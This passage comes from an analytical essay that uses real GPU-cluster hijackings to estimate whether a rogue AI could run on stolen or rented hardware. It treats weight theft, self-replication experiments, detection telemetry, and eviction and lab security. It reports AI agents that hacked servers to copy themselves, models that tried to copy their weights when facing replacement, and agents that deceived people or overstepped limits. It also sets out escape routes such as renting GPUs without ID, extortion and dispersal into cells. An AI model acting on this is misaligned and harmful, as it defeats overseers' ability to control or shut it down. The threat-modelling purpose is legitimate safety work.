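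In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether a GPU was training a model, using only the readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide. Their data covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 36 cryptocurrency mining runs. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of other runs for training. A cluster with 1,000 other runs a day would have about 31 false alarms a day. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings and acknowledge that the readings would need hardware protection when the operator is the suspect. An intruder with SANSAR's tools would defeat the method on an unprotected machine.

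Both systems could reveal a training job on a cluster meant only for inference (running finished models). An alarm for every training job would be useless on a cluster that trains models all day, and someone who hijacked an inference cluster's GPUs to run a model would look like any other customer.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares the current supplied to a GPU with the work its operator has declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a model only to permitted work, here idling and inference, so the system needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training and found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

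The check also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is tolerable for a single GPU, but at the same rate a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and an operator could require several alarms in a row before investigating. Kimpson also warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the check. The experiment did not test whether the check can tell one training job from another, which is harder and is what the owner of a training cluster would need.

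A simpler check is to compare the GPUs in use with the scheduler's records. If a GPU is drawing a lot of power and no job has reserved it, something is wrong. This would catch an intruder who ran an AI model outside the scheduler, provided the power reading was genuine. The cluster also needs to hold jobs to the GPUs recorded for them. UMBC discovered in 2026 that users could get more GPUs than they had requested by changing a setting on the node, which caused other jobs to run out of memory and crash.

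The comparison fails if the intruder submits the job under a stolen login, because the scheduler lists it as legitimate. Only the account's owner or the project's leader is likely to notice that nobody on the project asked for it. On a Ray cluster without authentication, the owner can see the job but has no reliable record of who submitted it.

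## What the cases show about GPU capacity and a rogue AI

In the known hijackings, no AI copied itself onto the machines. The cases are still useful evidence because a rogue AI trying to run on hijacked GPUs would face several problems that miners have already solved. It would need a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), a way into a cluster, GPUs with enough memory and fast links between them, and enough time before someone noticed.

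### A copy of the weights

Mining software is a small file that anyone can download, but a rogue AI would need a copy of its own weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes or more for a large model. How easily it could get them depends mainly on whether the developer has published them.

An AI that runs on a published model can download a new copy onto each machine it moves to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study for Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues told AI agents to break into a server and install a working model there. Most successful agents copied the weights directly from the first machine. A few noticed that the model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this.

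The developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private. An agent that uses such a model sends requests to the company's servers and never handles the files. Air and colleagues therefore could not test whether Claude and GPT models could copy themselves, and had them copy an open model, Qwen, instead. A rogue AI with private weights would have to steal them from its developer before it could copy itself.

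RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are easier to guard because they are so large. For high-security systems, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than eleven days. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training normally leaves many copies of a model on many machines. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

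The hijackings provide little evidence about whether a rogue AI could take its own weights. The ShadowRay attackers could reach their victims' models, but Oligo's reports do not show that anyone copied one, and the victims they describe were not frontier laboratories. An AI that failed to take its own weights could also use a weaker open model. Or it could send its requests to somebody else's exposed model server, as the agent that Symantec captured was built to do, and then it would need no GPUs of its own.

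### A way in

The evidence that intruders can get into clusters is much stronger. Intruders entered European supercomputers with stolen keys, and the Ray attackers mostly just submitted a job. Those intruders were people, but Air and colleagues have since shown that AI agents can break into simple targets and set up a model on them.

Each target was a web application with one security flaw and login details stored inside it. The agent had to find the flaw, get the login details, connect to the machine, transfer the weights and start the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate test, it spread through rented machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India, breaking into three of them in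 turn. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy. The targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and real web applications rarely store the login details of the machine they run on. The agents also had their target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

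For Ray clusters, human attackers had already dealt with most of that obstacle. An agent could send out test jobs as the ShadowRay 2.0 group did, and an open Dashboard is an easier target than any of the web applications in the study because an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw or steal a password. Finding a cluster with the right GPUs is harder than getting into one.

### Memory and fast links

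An operator normally loads all of a model's weights into GPU memory to run it at a useful speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB for its weights alone. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model needs at least two such servers, whereas a miner can use any single machine. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the working data the model builds up as it processes and generates text.

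The example is realistic, since Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. The number of servers needed depends on the hardware and on how the operator stores the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the weights to 500 GB, which would fit on one of these servers, but this usually lowers the model's quality. At one byte per parameter, the weights would just fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each.

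The two servers also need a fast enough link between them to work as one. A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a long series of layers. The operator can put the first half of the layers on one server and the rest on the other, so only an intermediate result for each token has to travel between them.

In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk estimated how fast such a link must be. Wijk works on threat models at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The estimate assumed a model ten times as large, with ten trillion parameters, spread over 20 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Each server would send the next about 32 kilobytes per token, so a link of one gigabyte a second could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this figure to be realistic and found that the GPUs would then run at perhaps 20 to 25% of capacity, which Wijk considered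 borderline but probably workable. Many data-centre networks are that fast, and a smaller model would normally need to send less data per token.

The first two rows below use rental prices from Air and colleagues. The other two use the same source's H100 price for the larger models.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Less than 80 GB | One A100 | $1–2 |
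| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | About 119 GB | Two H100s | $5–8 |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s in two servers | $40–64 |
| Wijk's example of ten trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 160 H100s in 20 servers | $400–640 |

The machines in a hijacked cluster are already networked, and the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every node. There is much less evidence that intruders have captured enough GPU memory. The A6000, the only GPU model that Oligo named from a compromised machine in 2024, has 48 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need 21 of them. The largest known Ray victim had more than a thousand nodes, but its price suggests that most had no GPU. A model can run on ordinary processors, but many times more slowly.

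Many of the GPUs that miners captured could probably have run a small model like Qwen3.6-27B. No published case describes a captured cluster that could clearly have run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed. The cluster on which ROME's agent mined may be an exception, but ROME's team did not publish the number of GPUs.

### Time before discovery

Copying a model takes much less time than most victims took to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Transferring a trillion-parameter model at one gigabit a second would take over two hours. Miners have stayed on Ray clusters for weeks, and perhaps up to a year.

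A rogue AI might last longer on hijacked GPUs than a cryptominer because its work looks more like the owner's, and the known methods for detecting miners would mostly fail to detect it. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and new model servers are routine where people develop AI.

An AI would, however, find it harder than a miner does to share a machine with the owner. A miner can take 60% of the processors and leave the rest, but a model has to keep its weights in GPU memory for as long as it runs. The trillion-parameter model would fill more than three quarters of the memory on two servers. The owner's next training job would probably run out of memory and crash, and an engineer looking for the cause would find a large program that none of the cluster's users had started, unless the intruder had hidden it in the way SANSAR describes. An AI would do best on GPUs that their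 owner had paid for and forgotten, but nobody knows how common those are among exposed clusters.

### How worrying the cases are

The attackers did not need to be especially skilled to hijack valuable clusters, and the owners often took weeks to notice. On many of these clusters, the attackers could also have stolen SSH keys and cloud passwords that gave access to other machines.

An AI could also withstand losing more of its machines than a miner could. Losing nine clusters out of ten would take away most of a miner's income, but an AI could start again from one surviving copy if it found new machines.

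However, the known victims were mostly academic sites and companies that had left an interface open. RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers, and the lowest should stop amateurs and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks. That level's requirements include access controls and a second login factor. An open Ray Dashboard had neither, and LRZ and CSCS introduced a second factor only after the 2020 intrusions. Because these clusters fell short of even RAND's lowest level, the cases are not evidence that the same methods would work against a well-defended one.

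There is also no public case of intruders taking over a frontier laboratory's training cluster. This matters because, according to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. The exposed clusters are part of the rest, and Air and colleagues say that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs.

How much this limits a rogue AI depends on whether it is trying to train a successor or only to keep itself running. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, whereas running it takes only a few. The captured hardware was therefore nowhere near enough to train a successor. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking while companies install more GPUs, which would make it easier for a rogue AI to find enough hardware to run on.

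It is less clear that an AI would try. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its tests, although models' success rate on such tasks when asked to do them rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models have tried to copy their weights in experiments designed to provoke this, for example after learning that their developers would replace them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents that routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish a hard task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. ROME's agent may have been an exception, but it could equally have started mining by accident.

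### Hijackings that nobody found

Researchers can count only the hijackings that somebody discovered and published, and those are not a fair sample of all hijackings. An intruder who quietly ran a model would leave fewer signs than a miner, so most known cases would involve mining even if other uses were fairly common.

The list also reflects where people looked. Oligo and Censys found exposed Dashboards by scanning the internet, which anyone can do, but outsiders cannot scan a frontier laboratory's internal cluster. A company that found an intruder there might also have commercial or security reasons not to disclose it.

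Suppose, for illustration, that one in five hijackings by someone running a large model became public. If there had been three such hijackings, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 51%, and if there had been ten, about 11%. On that assumption, the absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that such hijackings have not been common, but almost no evidence on whether there have been one or two.

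The selection effect also works in the other direction, because operators seldom publish the cases they deal with quickly. A frontier laboratory has a strong reason to notice missing capacity, because its own researchers compete for GPUs. It seems unlikely that anyone has held a large part of such a cluster for months without the laboratory finding out, though a few servers would be easier to miss.

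### Stealing or renting

An AI with money might not need to steal GPUs. In the 2024 discussion, Wijk noted that many sellers and cloud companies ask for very little identification. An AI could also pay people to buy GPUs in shops or set up a fake startup to order them. Another participant had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Together, the servers have 1,920 GB of GPU memory, more than enough for the trillion-parameter model.

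A sceptic in the same discussion replied that it is hard to stop an AI from earning money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. For example, governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers. Wijk doubted this would be enough, because so many untracked GPUs are already in circulation that cutting off the supply would take extreme measures, and some countries would probably keep looser rules.

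Wijk's argument is persuasive for a small number of GPUs. At the prices above, the trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year to run, which many small companies could afford. Renting a server instead of stealing one also lets the AI choose hardware that fits the model and avoids crashing an owner's jobs. Wijk did not expect rogue AIs to get 5% of the world's GPUs and agreed that rogue AIs would struggle to compete with legitimate companies unless those companies slowed down.

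Stealing GPU capacity would make more sense for an AI that had just escaped and had no money to rent it. The AI could also combine the two methods by renting new machines through a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense, as the ShadowRay attackers could have done. However, cloud companies often limit how many GPUs an account can rent, and the victim would eventually notice the bill.

A rogue AI could also mine on machines that are useless for running a large model and spend the income on renting suitable ones, but this would take a lot of machines. The share of the thousand-node cluster that miners used would have cost at most about $275 an hour to rent. The miners presumably earned much less than that, since otherwise people would rent cloud machines to mine on. If they earned a tenth of it, they made about $27 an hour, which is less than the $40 to $64 needed for the trillion-parameter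 model but more than enough for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, because nobody has published the actual rate of return, but the estimate suggests that an AI would find fraud or extortion more worthwhile than mining.

### How hard it would be to evict

Operators can remove an intruder from one cluster once they know about it, as ARCHER's did in ten days. Removing an intruder from every cluster at once is much harder. The ShadowRay 2.0 group, for example, kept returning after GitLab and GitHub closed its accounts. Many writers on rogue AI expect the same difficulty on a larger scale.

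*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, takes one of the strongest positions. It argues that shutting down servers stops working once an AI can replicate reliably, because the AI could hide and spread across the world's infrastructure. The survey judged that models at the time were well short of this ability. It put the threshold at software tasks that take people weeks, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about two hours, with a 50% success rate. That reassurance is out of date, because by June 2026 METR was reporting that agents could finish some projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where their progress was easy to check.

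In Wijk's more limited view, an AI split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, might survive even a concerted effort to remove it, as some hacker networks and insurgent groups have, but governments could still keep it small. The sceptic added that the more work such an AI does, the easier it is to detect.

Air and colleagues also write that there would be no single off switch, partly because each copy in their experiment carried its own weights and could run without contacting the others. Closing one control server would not stop the copies. Weights are also easy to store. The trillion-parameter model needs 16 GPUs to run, but an idle copy fits on an ordinary disk, so an AI that had lost all its GPUs could return if a program or accomplice reloaded it. Barnett describes proving that someone has deleted every copy of a model as an unsolved problem.

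In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme responses to an AI that has spread worldwide and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. They include shutting down the global internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI systems to fight it. Barnett notes that even these might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

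None of the hijackings comes close to that scenario. The miners lasted mainly because the owners did not know about them or left the Dashboard open afterwards, and nobody with real authority was trying to remove them everywhere. When European centres treated the intrusions as urgent in 2020, they disconnected about a dozen supercomputers within roughly a week. A rogue AI known to be dangerous would presumably provoke a much larger effort. But governments could not disconnect a cluster they had not found, and victims' records have often been unreliable evidence of where intruders were.

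An AI could also stay inside its developer's own systems, where it would already have GPUs and fast links and be close to its weights. METR studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The study covered February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

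### Security at the AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories publish little about how well they protect their clusters. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that no laboratory has publicly stated which of RAND's security levels it meets. The speaker adds that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Such a laptop would be a much easier target than a guarded data centre.

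RAND's second security level should stop most professional attackers who are looking for easy victims, which fairly describes the people behind ShadowRay. The third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth most operations by leading state hacking groups, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. An AI agent working inside a laboratory already has some legitimate access, so the third level is the first designed for a similar threat. RAND's recommendations include letting authorised users reach the model weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

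The fifth level still seems a distant goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for the level.

Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped treating self-replication alone as a reason for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger protections for a model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those protections in 2026. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Other parts of these policies may still cover the danger, since an AI that can replicate is probably also good at hacking.

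In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that, in a test of Anthropic's defences, its AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The exposed data included meeting notes, pay and job offers, and Slack messages (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). Anthropic said that nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

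The intrusion is weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's GPUs. A company's payroll software and its training cluster should be on separate systems, and nothing published suggests that Cathedral's agents got from one to the other. Anthropic also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed the access the same day, much faster than ShadowRay's victims did. But almost all the public information about what the agents did not reach comes from Anthropic.

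Internal messages can still be useful to an intruder. Employees sometimes paste passwords into them, and in 2020 the intruders searched for leftover passwords like these to get from one machine to the next. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a developer's most valuable methods are spread across documents, conversations and source code, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A few messages explaining how to train a better model would pass through a slow connection in seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take days.
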